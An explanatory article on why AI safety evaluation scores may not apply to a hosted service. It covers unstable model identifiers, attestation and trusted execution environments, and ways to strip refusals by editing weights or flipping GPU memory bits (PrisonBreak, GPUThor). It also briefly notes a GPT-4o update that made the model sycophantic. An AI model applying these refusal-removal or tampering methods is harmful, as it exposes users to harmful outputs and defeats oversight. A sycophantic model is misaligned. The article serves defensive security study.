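# How AI safety evaluations depend on the integrity of the infrastructure that runs the model

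## What a behavioral evaluation assumes about the machine

A behavioral evaluation assesses an AI model by its outputs. The evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, records the answers and computes a score, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and regulators, customers and researchers treat them as evidence about the product that people use.

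The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces and that determine how the model responds to an input. To get answers from it, somebody has to load the file onto computers, usually racks of graphics processors (GPUs) in a data center, and run software that prepares the input, chooses each piece of the output and screens the result. Few customers own such machines, so most send their requests through an application programming interface (API) to a company that does. The served system is everything on that company's side that shapes an answer, from the weights down to the hardware.

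An evaluator always tests a particular served system on particular machines. The score applies to another system only if the two match in the ways that affect behavior, and anyone who controls the machines can make the systems differ in those ways without interfering with the test.

### From a test score to a claim about a service

Suppose a model scored R on a test, and a developer concludes that the service now answering her requests behaves accordingly. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) splits this kind of conclusion into two claims. The first is that some configuration took the test and showed the behavior. The second is that people who later use the same model name reach that configuration. An evaluator can be completely right about the first claim without knowing whether the second is true.

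In their notation, an identifier $i$, such as a public model name, resolves to a configuration $r(i;c)$ in a context $c$. The context may be a date, a region, an account or a route through the provider's network. The identifier is stable over a set of contexts $C$ if $r(i;c)$ is the same for every $c$ in $C$. A safety claim is "bound" only if its identifier is stable over all the contexts in which people intend to rely on the claim. An unbound claim may still be true of the configuration that the evaluator tested, but nobody can find that configuration again.

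Ordinary software mostly avoids this problem. Firmware auditors identify the file they examined by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if any bit changes, so a reader can check whether another file is the same one. Hosted models have no such identifier. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually flattering and agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The name GPT-4o stayed the same, so a researcher who had tested the model a week earlier could not tell whether the findings still held.

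For the developer's conclusion to go through, at least these things have to match:

- The weights, including their precision. Hosts often round weights to fewer bits to save memory. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined seven companies that host models and found only one, Together AI, that disclosed the precision of each model it served.
- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text, along with any documents or tools the service adds.
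- The sampling settings. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and software then picks one. The "temperature" setting controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which cites earlier experiments by Huang and colleagues, changing settings like this one is enough to raise the rate of harmful answers substantially, with the weights untouched.
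- The filters, separate programs that block certain requests or answers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, as Abraham and Bucknall note, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently depending on where the customer buys it.
- The inference code, which splits text into tokens, groups requests and runs the weights on the hardware.
- The numerical behavior of that code on that hardware.

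A model's answer can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. Inference servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order. The output usually stays the same, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer follows from the new token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which the next word changes from "eggs" to "butter". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Many people assume this gives the same output every time, but accuracy and answer length varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Using 32-bit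 arithmetic greatly reduced the variation.

Those experiments did not measure refusals, and most such flips would probably have little effect on an average over thousands of prompts, so they are weak evidence that a safety score would move much. They do show that requiring identical text is too strict a test of whether two systems are identical.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, build the necessary slack into a definition. A service has integrity on a set of inputs $X$ if, for every input $x$ in $X$,

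$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon$$

where $S(x)$ is the probability distribution over complete answers from the service, $M^*(x)$ is the distribution from the model the customer contracted for, $D$ is an agreed measure of distance between the two, and $\epsilon$ leaves room for harmless numerical differences. (A second condition, that the bill be correct, matters less here.) To get the developer's inference, put the evaluated system in the place of $M^*$. A great deal then hangs on $X$. A service could stay within $\epsilon$ on every ordinary prompt and depart wildly from the tested system on a trigger phrase that nobody thought to include.

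Evaluators can narrow the gap between test conditions and conditions of use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that test conditions reflect conditions of use as far as is practical. It treats prompt format and inference settings as part of the test protocol. The guidance is mainly about capability tests and does not cover refusal testing. Even if an evaluator matches a service's conditions during a test, they cannot prevent the provider from changing those conditions later.

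### The layers under the model

A request passes through a stack of software and hardware, and different parties control different parts of it.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Builds the prompt, calls the model, shows the answer | The developer |
| API gateway | Checks the caller's account, applies content policies, routes and bills the request | The provider, or a reseller |
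| Inference server | Holds the weights, batches requests, picks tokens | The provider |
| Operating system | Manages the server's files, memory and programs | The provider |
| Hypervisor | Divides one physical server into several virtual machines | The cloud company |
| Firmware | Starts the machine and sets up its security features | The cloud company installs it; hardware makers write most of it |
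| Chip | Executes everything above | The chip maker designs it; the cloud company has it in the building |

Software in a lower layer generally has control over the layers above it. The operating system can normally alter the inference server's files and memory, and the hypervisor can normally read and change the memory of every virtual machine it runs. A behavioral evaluation runs in the application layer, at the top, where it has access only to requests, responses and a model name, and it assumes that the layers below are working as they should.

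The table describes a provider that rents its machines. A provider with its own data centers controls everything from the gateway down to the firmware. Zhou and colleagues also describe deployments inside the customer's own environment, deployments through intermediaries, and decentralized deployments in which different parties run different pieces of a single model. Some designs let an operator run the machine without seeing the data on it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* puts the platform operator in charge of the physical host, firmware rollout and launching virtual machines, but denies it access to unencrypted weights, model keys and decrypted memory. Enforcing this restriction requires special hardware, because whoever runs the hypervisor could otherwise see that data.

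### What one API call establishes

Suppose a developer is building a homework helper for teenagers. She has read that a certain model refuses nearly all requests for instructions on self-harm, and she connects her application to the provider's API. Her application receives a TLS certificate during connection setup, then the name of a model and some text.

TLS is the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Its certificate establishes that an evaluator's connection ends at someone who holds the private key for that web domain. If she bought access through a reseller, the certificate is the reseller's. The encryption stops others on the network from reading or altering the traffic. Neither the certificate nor the encryption is evidence of what software runs behind the domain. Such evidence would be an addition to the protocol. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz,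 Thaler and colleagues, is the internet engineering community's reference description of this kind of evidence, and it mentions a certificate extension or a new certificate type as places to put it.

The model name in an API response is whatever the provider's software puts there. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and found no public way to trace a response back to the evaluation of the exact version that produced it. Anthropic came closest by stating that it ran its evaluations on a fixed version that customers can call, though some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest values across several internal versions. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only one rater did the scoring, which would be a concern if the result depended on fine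 distinctions, but one counterexample would disprove the finding that no company offers this kind of tracing, and the researchers looked for one.

OpenAI has offered a more specific identifier than the model name, a field called system_fingerprint that is supposed to identify the backend configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis tested it for two months in spring 2026. They sent the same prompt from the same account, with temperature zero and a fixed random seed, to six model names, and collected 69,600 fingerprints. The number of different values per name ranged from 37, for a dated version from May 2024, to 223. No single value accounted for more than 18.8 percent of the responses under any name. With this much variation, a customer cannot use the field to recognize the system an evaluator tested. The variation does not show that the models were drifting, because OpenAI has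 never fully documented what the field means and a new fingerprint need not mean new behavior.

She has only the text left to go on. It is one sample from a distribution of possible outputs, and she would expect roughly the same polite refusal from the tested system and from many others. She could rerun the safety test herself if the contract allows it, but six of the nine providers have terms that either restrict benchmarking outright or restrict competing uses in language that might cover such a test.

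She has little evidence for the required matches. Her only evidence about the weights is a label that the provider chose, and her only evidence about the sampling settings is the values she asked for. She has no evidence about the provider's own prompts, the filters, the inference code or the numerical behavior.

Replicate, another hosting company, offers a better identifier. It labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and a customer can later request that exact version. This prevents accidental drift between the model that was evaluated and the one the customer uses, but the customer still has to trust that Replicate's machines loaded the version the hash identifies.

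### Changed systems, swapped models, copied weights

An evaluation's results may not apply to the deployed model if someone changes the system. A privileged operator, meaning a person or program with administrative control over the machines or code that serve a model, might edit a prompt. An intruder might alter the weights, or a software update might introduce a bug. The change need not be malicious, and Ristea and Mavroudis take routine maintenance as their baseline case. To detect such changes, an outsider needs a trustworthy record of what is running to compare with a record of what the evaluator tested.

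It can also fail because a provider or reseller serves a different model under the advertised name. The usual motive is cost, since a smaller or more coarsely rounded model is cheaper to run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) adds a motive more relevant to safety: a provider might substitute a version without its safety training so that customers get fewer refusals. This is a hypothetical scenario used to motivate a protocol, but modified models of this kind are easy to download. The same sort of record would expose a swap if it came from a source the provider could not fake.

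When someone steals a model's weights, the evaluated service may keep working exactly as it did in the test. The thief can run the copy on other machines without the filters, system prompt or monitoring, and can retrain it to refuse less. The published score is still accurate for the original service, but it doesn't measure the copy's behavior, and inspecting the original service's answers won't reveal that the copy exists. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) lists compromised host machines, network taps and the model's own output stream as routes by which weights can leak.

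Security engineers would call the first two of these failures of integrity, the requirement that code and data remain as an authorized party set them. Copying the weights is a failure of confidentiality, the requirement that unauthorized parties cannot read the data.

People tend to forget a further property, freshness, which is the guarantee that memory holds the latest value written and not an older valid one. If the provider repairs a faulty filter on Tuesday, an attacker who controls the machine can put Monday's copy back. The provider wrote every byte of that copy, so a check that verifies only who wrote it will pass, and the service will run with the old fault.

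Encrypting memory keeps its contents confidential but does not automatically prevent tampering. An attacker who cannot read an encrypted block may still be able to overwrite it, or to save a copy and restore it later.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator. The processor encrypts the area's data before it leaves the chip and decrypts it only for computation. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* says TEEs protect data integrity, data confidentiality and code integrity even if an attacker has compromised the operating system, but it does not list freshness among these protections.

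Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect one application at a time. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine, so the user doesn't have to trust the hypervisor. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have similar protection.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the effect as a separation between who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. In the security company Irregular's account of the standard setup for AI services, the model owner and the user both want protection from the cloud provider that hosts them. Someone checking a safety evaluation has a somewhat different worry, because the model owner may be the one under suspicion.

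Isolation alone doesn't help someone connecting over the internet, who cannot see whether the TEE is switched on or what is inside it. That person needs attestation, which is a signed report of the measurements a machine recorded. The report is signed with a hardware key, and each measurement is a hash of code or data that the machine loaded.

1. In the factory, the manufacturer installs a private signing key in the chip, or the chip generates its own. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. The private key is supposed to stay inside the hardware.
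2. When the machine starts, a small program in read-only memory measures the next program, the bootloader, and stores the result where the bootloader cannot change it. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel, and so on up. Because each stage measures the next before starting it, a doctored kernel runs too late to hide its own hash.
3. The party doing the checking, called the verifier, sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
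4. The chip signs the measurements together with the nonce. The result is the attestation report.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes it expects from approved software.

To protect a model, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, recommends that the owner store the weights in encrypted form and hand over the decryption key only after a successful check. Handing over the key on this condition is called key release.

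Attestation depends on a private key, and anyone who extracts that key can forge reports. Secure boot, which lets a device start only software signed by the manufacturer, needs no secret on the device because it uses only a public key there, as Ruiloba Portilla explains.

In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, one party may play several roles. This matters for evaluations because if the model provider runs the machine, supplies the reference values and operates the verifier, the customer must still take the provider's word, as she did when she had only the model name.

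### What a valid report does not establish

If the signature is valid, the nonce is correct and every measurement matches, the verifier knows which software the machine loaded. But a hash identifies a program that leaks data or drops a safety filter as reliably as it identifies a sound one, so someone must have inspected the program itself. Applying the evaluation's results to the deployed service also requires a record of the tested system's measurements, taken at the time of the test. Without that record, the customer can identify the software serving her but can't check whether it is the software that was evaluated.

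A report also covers only what somebody measured. The chain in step 2 begins at startup and might end with the kernel. The report will omit weights the server loads an hour later, a system prompt it fetches from a database, or a temperature sent with each request, unless the measured software measures them too. Two services could therefore produce identical reports while running different models.

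Then there is time. The nonce proves that the chip signed after the verifier asked. The values it signed may be much older, since a machine can store its startup measurements and sign them weeks later, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine's state can change the moment after signing. (They call the recency of a report "freshness" as well, which is a different property from the freshness of memory.)

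The answers also have to come from the attested machine. The five steps don't prevent an operator from showing a customer a valid report from one server while another server generates the replies. To prevent this, Ristea and Mavroudis propose that the service sign its outputs with a key that the attestation report ties to the TEE. If the provider also commits to the weights and settings at startup, any change to the configuration produces a different report, and the identifier becomes stable by construction. They concede that this fails against a provider who controls all of the attestation machinery, and that running it at commercial scale would be expensive.

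All of this depends on the secrets stored in the hardware staying protected, and researchers have repeatedly shown that they may not, most prominently with the 2025 attack TEE.fail. A report about one machine also doesn't cover copies of the weights elsewhere.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues surveyed defenses against a dishonest provider and found that none of the ten cryptographic or hardware defenses works without that provider's cooperation. They also reviewed seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, and found no requirement that customers be able to verify which model processed their request.

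## Altered weights: edited model files and flipped bits in GPU memory

Someone can make a model stop refusing harmful requests by changing its weights, either in the file on disk before the server loads it or in the GPU's memory while the server is answering users. In both cases, the published safety score no longer applies to the service. Engineers have good tools for detecting a changed file but much less in place for detecting changes in memory, where flipping a couple of dozen bits can be enough to stop the refusals.

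### Editing the file

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training, after it has learned most of what it can do, and the refusals are fairly easy to remove. One method is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little longer on new examples. A small set of examples that pair harmful questions with helpful answers can undo much of the safety training and leave the model's other abilities mostly intact.

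Another method requires no training. While a model reads a prompt, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that in many chat models the activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ along a single direction, and that the model tends to refuse when its activations point that way. Someone with the model file can edit the weights so that no layer writes anything along that direction. The edited model behaves much as before, except that it no longer refuses.

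Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) applied this edit to ten open models in *PRISONBREAK*, as a comparison for their own attack. They sent each model 159 harmful requests from the standard test set HarmBench and used a classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful. The unaltered models gave harmful answers to 9.1 percent of the requests on average, and the edited ones to 79.8 percent. Average accuracy on a set of general-ability tests fell by 0.16 points, from 61.6, so a customer who checked only those scores would have no reason to suspect the edit. The edit nonetheless changed 4.6 billion weights per model on average, roughly a third of the total.

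### Hashes and signatures

A hash reveals any change to a file if whoever loads the file has the correct hash to compare it with. An attacker who can replace a file on a download site can often replace the hash posted next to it. Publishers can guard against this by signing the hash with a private key that the download site doesn't hold.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a specification and a tool for signing models this way. A large model comes as many files, so the tool hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Before loading the model, the server checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

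A valid signature identifies who signed the files but doesn't show how the model behaves. Someone who removes the refusals from an open model can publish the result with a valid signature under their own name. When a host rounds the weights to fewer bits, the resulting file no longer matches the publisher's manifest. Unless the host signs the converted copy too, nobody can connect it to the original by its hash.

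Quantizing a tampered model, which rounds its weights to lower precision, doesn't reliably undo the tampering. In *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) altered a few weights or bits in 16-bit models to remove refusals, then quantized the models. Quantizing to either of two 8-bit formats changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 5 percent, while quantizing to 4 bits lowered it by 35 percent on average.

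These checks all happen when the server reads the file. The server then copies the weights into GPU memory and may answer requests from that copy for weeks. The signature scheme doesn't check the copy, so the model in memory can change while the file on disk still passes every check.

### How Rowhammer flips a bit

GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes it on a schedule, every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the memory on many workstation GPUs. The cells sit in rows, and reading one cell activates its whole row. Each activation slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. A program that activates one row many thousands of times between refreshes can disturb a neighboring cell enough to flip its bit. Researchers described this effect, called Rowhammer, in CPU memory in 2014.

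Operating systems and GPUs normally stop one program from writing to another program's data. Rowhammer gets around this restriction because attackers access only their own rows of memory, but doing so repeatedly can electrically disturb nearby rows and flip bits in them.

Memory makers have responded with chips that detect unusually busy rows and recharge the neighboring rows early. Many GPUs also offer an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits beside the data. The ECC on NVIDIA's workstation cards can repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte chunk and can detect two without repairing them. If three bits flip, it may change the wrong bit and report the error as corrected. ECC also uses about 6 percent of the card's memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent, so some owners leave it off.

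Flipping a single bit can greatly change a weight because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit floating-point number has ten bits for its digits and five for its exponent. Coalson and colleagues give the example of a weight of about −0.1094, which is $-1.75 \times 2^{-4}$. Flipping a digit bit might change it only slightly, to $-1.875 \times 2^{-4}$, but flipping an exponent bit can turn it into $-1.75 \times 2^{12}$, or −7,168.

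### PrisonBreak: removing refusals with 5 to 25 flips

PrisonBreak is an attack that removes a model's refusals by flipping a few chosen bits in memory. It targets a company that serves a safety-trained model on a GPU shared with other customers. The customers' programs take turns on the processor, but their data stay in memory between turns. The attacker is another customer who can run code on the same GPU with ordinary privileges. The attack assumes that the operating system works correctly, error correction (ECC) is off, and the attacker knows the model's weights, which are public if the model is open. The platform must also use a particular, popular memory allocator and move idle programs to CPU memory when the GPU's memory fills up.

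If the attack works, the model answers harmful requests from every user, with no special wording in the prompt, until somebody reloads it.

Coalson and colleagues first tested the idea in software, assuming that an attacker could flip any bit. They then carried out the whole attack on five of the models, using an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that drew a harmful answer.

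| Model | Unaltered | Simulated flips | Number of flips | Change in general accuracy (points) | Real flips on an A6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 12.0 | 94.3 | 5 | −1.3 | 91.2 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 18.2 | 93.1 | 12 | −2.5 | |
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 10.7 | 90.6 | 20 | −4.1 | |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 86.8 | 25 | −1.9 | |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.1 | 85.5 | 18 | −4.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3 | 86.8 | 20 | +0.1 | 70.4 |
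| Llama 3 70B | 8.2 | 98.1 | 18 | −2.6 | |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8.2 | 86.8 | 13 | −1.0 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 9.4 | 80.5 | 25 | −4.1 | |
| Qwen2 7B | 13.8 | 93.1 | 25 | −1.0 | 69.2 |

A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights occupies 112 billion bits, so the largest of these changes, 25 flips, altered

$$\frac{25}{7 \times 10^{9} \times 16} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-10}$$

of them, or about 2 in every 10 billion.

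On average, PrisonBreak's simulated attack raised the rate of harmful answers to 89.6 percent and lowered general accuracy by 2.3 points. GCG, a prompt attack that appends a computed string of text to each request, reached 51.9 percent on the same models. The refusal-direction edit reached 79.8 percent and did less damage to general ability, but it requires billions of changes, far more than Rowhammer could produce. An older bit-flip method, adapted from attacks on image classifiers, reached 67.3 percent and lowered accuracy by 15.5 points. Its success rate is probably too high, since many of its "harmful" answers were repetitive nonsense, which the classifier tended to count as harmful because the model hadn't refused. The same classifier scored PrisonBreak's answers, but these were only occasionally repetitive nonsense.

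The hardware results are a little weaker. The researchers searched eight banks (blocks of rows) of the A6000's memory, found only ten cells they could flip, and used two of them. Because the platform kept moving the model out of GPU memory and back, they could place different weights on the same two cells in turn. Every planned flip succeeded. The five models needed 19 to 25 flips each and lost 3.3 points of accuracy on average. Llama 3 8B lost 6.0 points, which an attentive operator might notice.

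Larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones. The amount of safety training made some difference. The Vicuna models, which had the simplest kind, needed 5 to 20 flips, and the others needed 13 to 25. The attacker doesn't always need the exact weights. Flipping bits chosen on an earlier training stage of Tulu 3 made 70.4 percent of the finished model's answers harmful, and flipping bits chosen on a Vicuna model did the same to 49.1 percent of answers from Llama 2 7B, which Vicuna is based on. Keeping a fine-tuned version of an open model private therefore gives a company only partial protection. The transfer mostly failed between Qwen2 models of different sizes, at 16.4 percent.

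The attack also left the refusal direction largely in place. In a Vicuna model, activations for harmful prompts still pointed toward refusal about as strongly as before, but the model answered the prompts anyway. A monitor that checks whether the model's internal refusal signal is missing would probably not detect this kind of tampering.

All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest has 70 billion weights. The numbers may well differ for current models. If the model is closed, an attacker would first have to steal the weights or guess at a closely related model.

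### Models with fewer bits per weight

Many hosts now serve models in 8-bit or 4-bit formats, which appears to offer some protection. Zahran and colleagues ran a similar attack in software on Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3 8B. With up to 25 changes, the 16-bit versions gave harmful answers more than 80 percent of the time. The 8-bit integer (INT8) versions did so less than 50 percent of the time, and the 8-bit floating-point (FP8) versions less than 20 percent.

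They then allowed up to 150 flips. The FP8 models stayed below 65 percent, but the INT8 and 4-bit models reached high rates. An integer has no exponent, so one flip can't multiply a weight by thousands, which probably explains some of the resistance. It can't explain all of it, because FP8 has an exponent and held up best. Since 150 flips is still a tiny change to a model with billions of weights, lower precision makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

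### From GPUHammer to GPUThor

The hardware evidence has grown quickly since the discovery of two usable cells on one card, which alone would be weak grounds for worrying about GPU memory in general. Most of the newer evidence comes from work at the University of Toronto.

| Attack | Published | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | Damaged models' accuracy, ECC off |
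| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | Took over the host computer, ECC and IOMMU off |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | Took over the host computer, ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Took over the host computer, ECC off, IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | Took over the host computer, ECC on, IOMMU on |

The flip rates are for cards with ECC off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

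*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete GPU. The researchers found up to eight flips across four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000 and used them to lower the accuracy of machine-learning models by as much as 80 percent. A user would notice such crude damage. NVIDIA responded with a security notice that recommended ECC. In a passage quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the company pointed out that the researchers' own tests showed ECC mitigating the problem, which was correct for the attacks known at the time.

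The three attacks of April 2026 targeted page tables, which a GPU uses to translate a program's addresses into physical locations in memory. An attacker who flips the right bit in a page table can gain control of the table, and then read and write anything on the card. GDDRHammer and GeForge also reached the host computer's main memory, provided the IOMMU was off, which is the default BIOS setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that the GeForge team induced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000. It also reports that most of the 25 GPUs tested with GDDR6 were vulnerable, while newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7 withstood the attacks.

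In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) also got past the IOMMU. The host's GPU driver trusts certain messages from the GPU, and the researchers forged these to obtain a root shell, which gives full administrative control of the computer. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. They ran their tests with ECC off, which they considered realistic because they had found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

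*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that condition. It tested four workstation cards and, with ECC off, found about 73,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000, 75,000 on the A4500, 378,000 on the A5000 and 114,000 on the A6000. An ordinary program could gain root access in 0.6 to 1.2 minutes. With GPUHammer's methods, the same attack on the A6000 took 21.9 hours.

With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same 16-byte chunk. The researchers turned ECC on for the A6000 and spent about a day on each of four banks. They recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair and one triple flip that it silently "repaired" into a wrong value. That one silent error was enough for root access, even with the IOMMU on. Detected errors could also be enough, but only with the IOMMU off, because the GPU shuts down about 10 milliseconds after such an error and the takeover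 needs less than one millisecond. Either way, the attacker needed about four days to prepare on the card and under two minutes to carry out the attack.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on. But the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000, because they had rented the other cards from a cloud provider that gave them no way to switch ECC on.

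NVIDIA learned of GPUThor in April 2026 and issued new guidance in August. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, NVIDIA now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, monitoring error counts and reviewing which users share a GPU. It no longer presents ECC as a complete fix, and a driver update can't fully fix the problem either because the fault is in the hardware. NVIDIA also says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover. The experiments support this for the detected errors, 26 of which were usable. The one silent error is a counterexample, though an attacker might search for a long time before finding another like it.

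### Data-center GPUs with HBM

Large AI services mostly run on data-center GPUs such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a different type of DRAM made of stacked chips. When GPUThor was published, nobody had shown a Rowhammer attack on a data-center GPU with HBM. Lin and colleagues got no bit flips with GPUThor on an A30, which has HBM2, or on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-center cards with GDDR6. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA also reported no flips on the HBM2e devices tested with GPUThor's patterns.

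This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers had tuned their method to the defenses in one family of workstation cards and tried it on one gigabyte of memory per additional GPU. The A10 uses the same chip design as the vulnerable A6000, so it may be protected by a different defense in its memory, which someone could later learn to evade. HBM isn't inherently immune either, since Olgun and colleagues measured Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips in 2023, though on a laboratory board instead of a GPU. NVIDIA's earlier notice also lists Hopper and Blackwell among the GPU generations that Rowhammer may affect.

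The GPUThor paper notes that the A100 uses the same class of ECC, so a triple flip on an A100 could also get past the ECC if an attacker managed to cause one. Nobody has reported such a flip, though some press coverage raised the possibility that GPUThor works on the A100.

The demonstrated risk to evaluations is for open models running on workstation cards, in small clouds or on a company's own machines. The attacker could be another customer, a malicious software package or an AI agent that can run its own GPU code, since all three would start from the same position.

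### Whether an attacker would bother

A Rowhammer attack makes sense mainly for an outsider who wants to change the answers that other people get, perhaps to embarrass a competitor or harm its users. A privileged operator can load a different file instead. Someone who only wants harmful answers can download an open model, remove its refusals with the file edit and run it at home. The file edit also damages the model's general ability less than PrisonBreak does.

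That outsider starts with no ability to write to the victim's memory, so they can't simply overwrite the weights instead of flipping bits in them. This was a good defense of PrisonBreak's threat model in 2024, but it is weaker now. An attacker in nearly the same position, running an ordinary program on an A6000 with ECC off, can use GPUBreach or GPUThor to take over the whole machine. They could then overwrite the weights, rewrite the system prompt or switch off the filters (or copy the weights, which raises separate problems). They would have little reason to spend about nine days of GPU time finding the right 25 bits, as Coalson and colleagues did for Llama 2 7B.

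Turning on ECC makes the direct approach even less attractive, because ECC corrects the isolated bit flips that PrisonBreak uses. Nobody has shown that direct flips can selectively remove refusals with ECC on.

So PrisonBreak is probably not the most likely way for someone to break into an AI service. But if 5 bit flips can raise a model's rate of harmful answers from 12 to 94 percent, a check of the weights that tolerates small differences could miss a deliberate change.

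### Checking weights while the model runs

Coalson and colleagues tested several lightweight defenses on three models each. The best weight-based defense, which forces every weight back into its layer's original range before each answer, cut the share of harmful answers from 87.2 to 9.6 percent. The share rose to 70.2 percent when the researchers chose bit flips that kept the weights within those ranges. Instructing the model to consider the user's intentions before answering lowered the share to 7.8 percent, but it rose to 88.7 percent when the attackers planned for this defense.

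None of these defenses compared the weights with an exact record of what they should be. An operator could make such a record by hashing the weights in GPU memory right after loading a verified file, then repeating the hash at intervals. Any flip changes the hash, so an attacker can't avoid detection by choosing different bits. Checking a random 1 percent of the weights would be faster, but if 25 weights had changed, the sample would have only a 22 percent chance of including any of them. A full check every few minutes should be practical, even with the added work of hashing, because an A6000 at its rated speed can read the 14 gigabytes of a 7-billion-weight model in about a fiftieth of a second. PrisonBreak's flips persist until the model is reloaded, and a check every ten minutes would limit the exposure to about ten minutes. Reloading the model from a verified file every night would also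 remove the flips, but it wouldn't reveal that they had occurred.

Error counts can also warn of an attack. An attack on a card with ECC enabled tends to produce a burst of corrected errors, and every detected double flip shuts down the GPU. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that it recorded the silent triple flip as an ordinary correction. Memory errors also happen by accident. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which covers 11.7 million hours of operation on A100 and H100 GPUs, describes a double-bit error in an H100 that ended a user's job and took 19 hours to recover from. An operator who sees such an error has good reason to investigate but can't conclude that someone caused it.

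Rehashing works well against an attacker who can only flip a few bits. It is much weaker against one who controls the machine, because that person can alter the checking program or restore the correct weights whenever it runs. An attacker may also target something other than the weights. In one of the GPUBreach experiments, Lin and colleagues changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does much of a model's arithmetic. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent. A hash of the weights would not have detected the change, because every weight was still correct. The researchers didn't try to remove refusals this way, and a fault in basic arithmetic seems a crude way to do it.

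A customer can't hash the contents of the provider's memory, but she can send the model harmful requests if her contract allows it. Ten requests would almost certainly be enough to expose a model whose rate of harmful answers had risen from 9 to 90 percent. This test would not work against a change that stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears, and researchers have already used bit flips to plant such backdoors in image classifiers.

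An attestation report that covers only startup would not help her either, because it would look the same before and after the flips. To detect them, the report would need a recent hash of the weights in memory, computed by a checking program that the hardware had measured and the attacker could not alter.

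## Changes made by the operator: Grok's prompts and Anthropic's serving bugs

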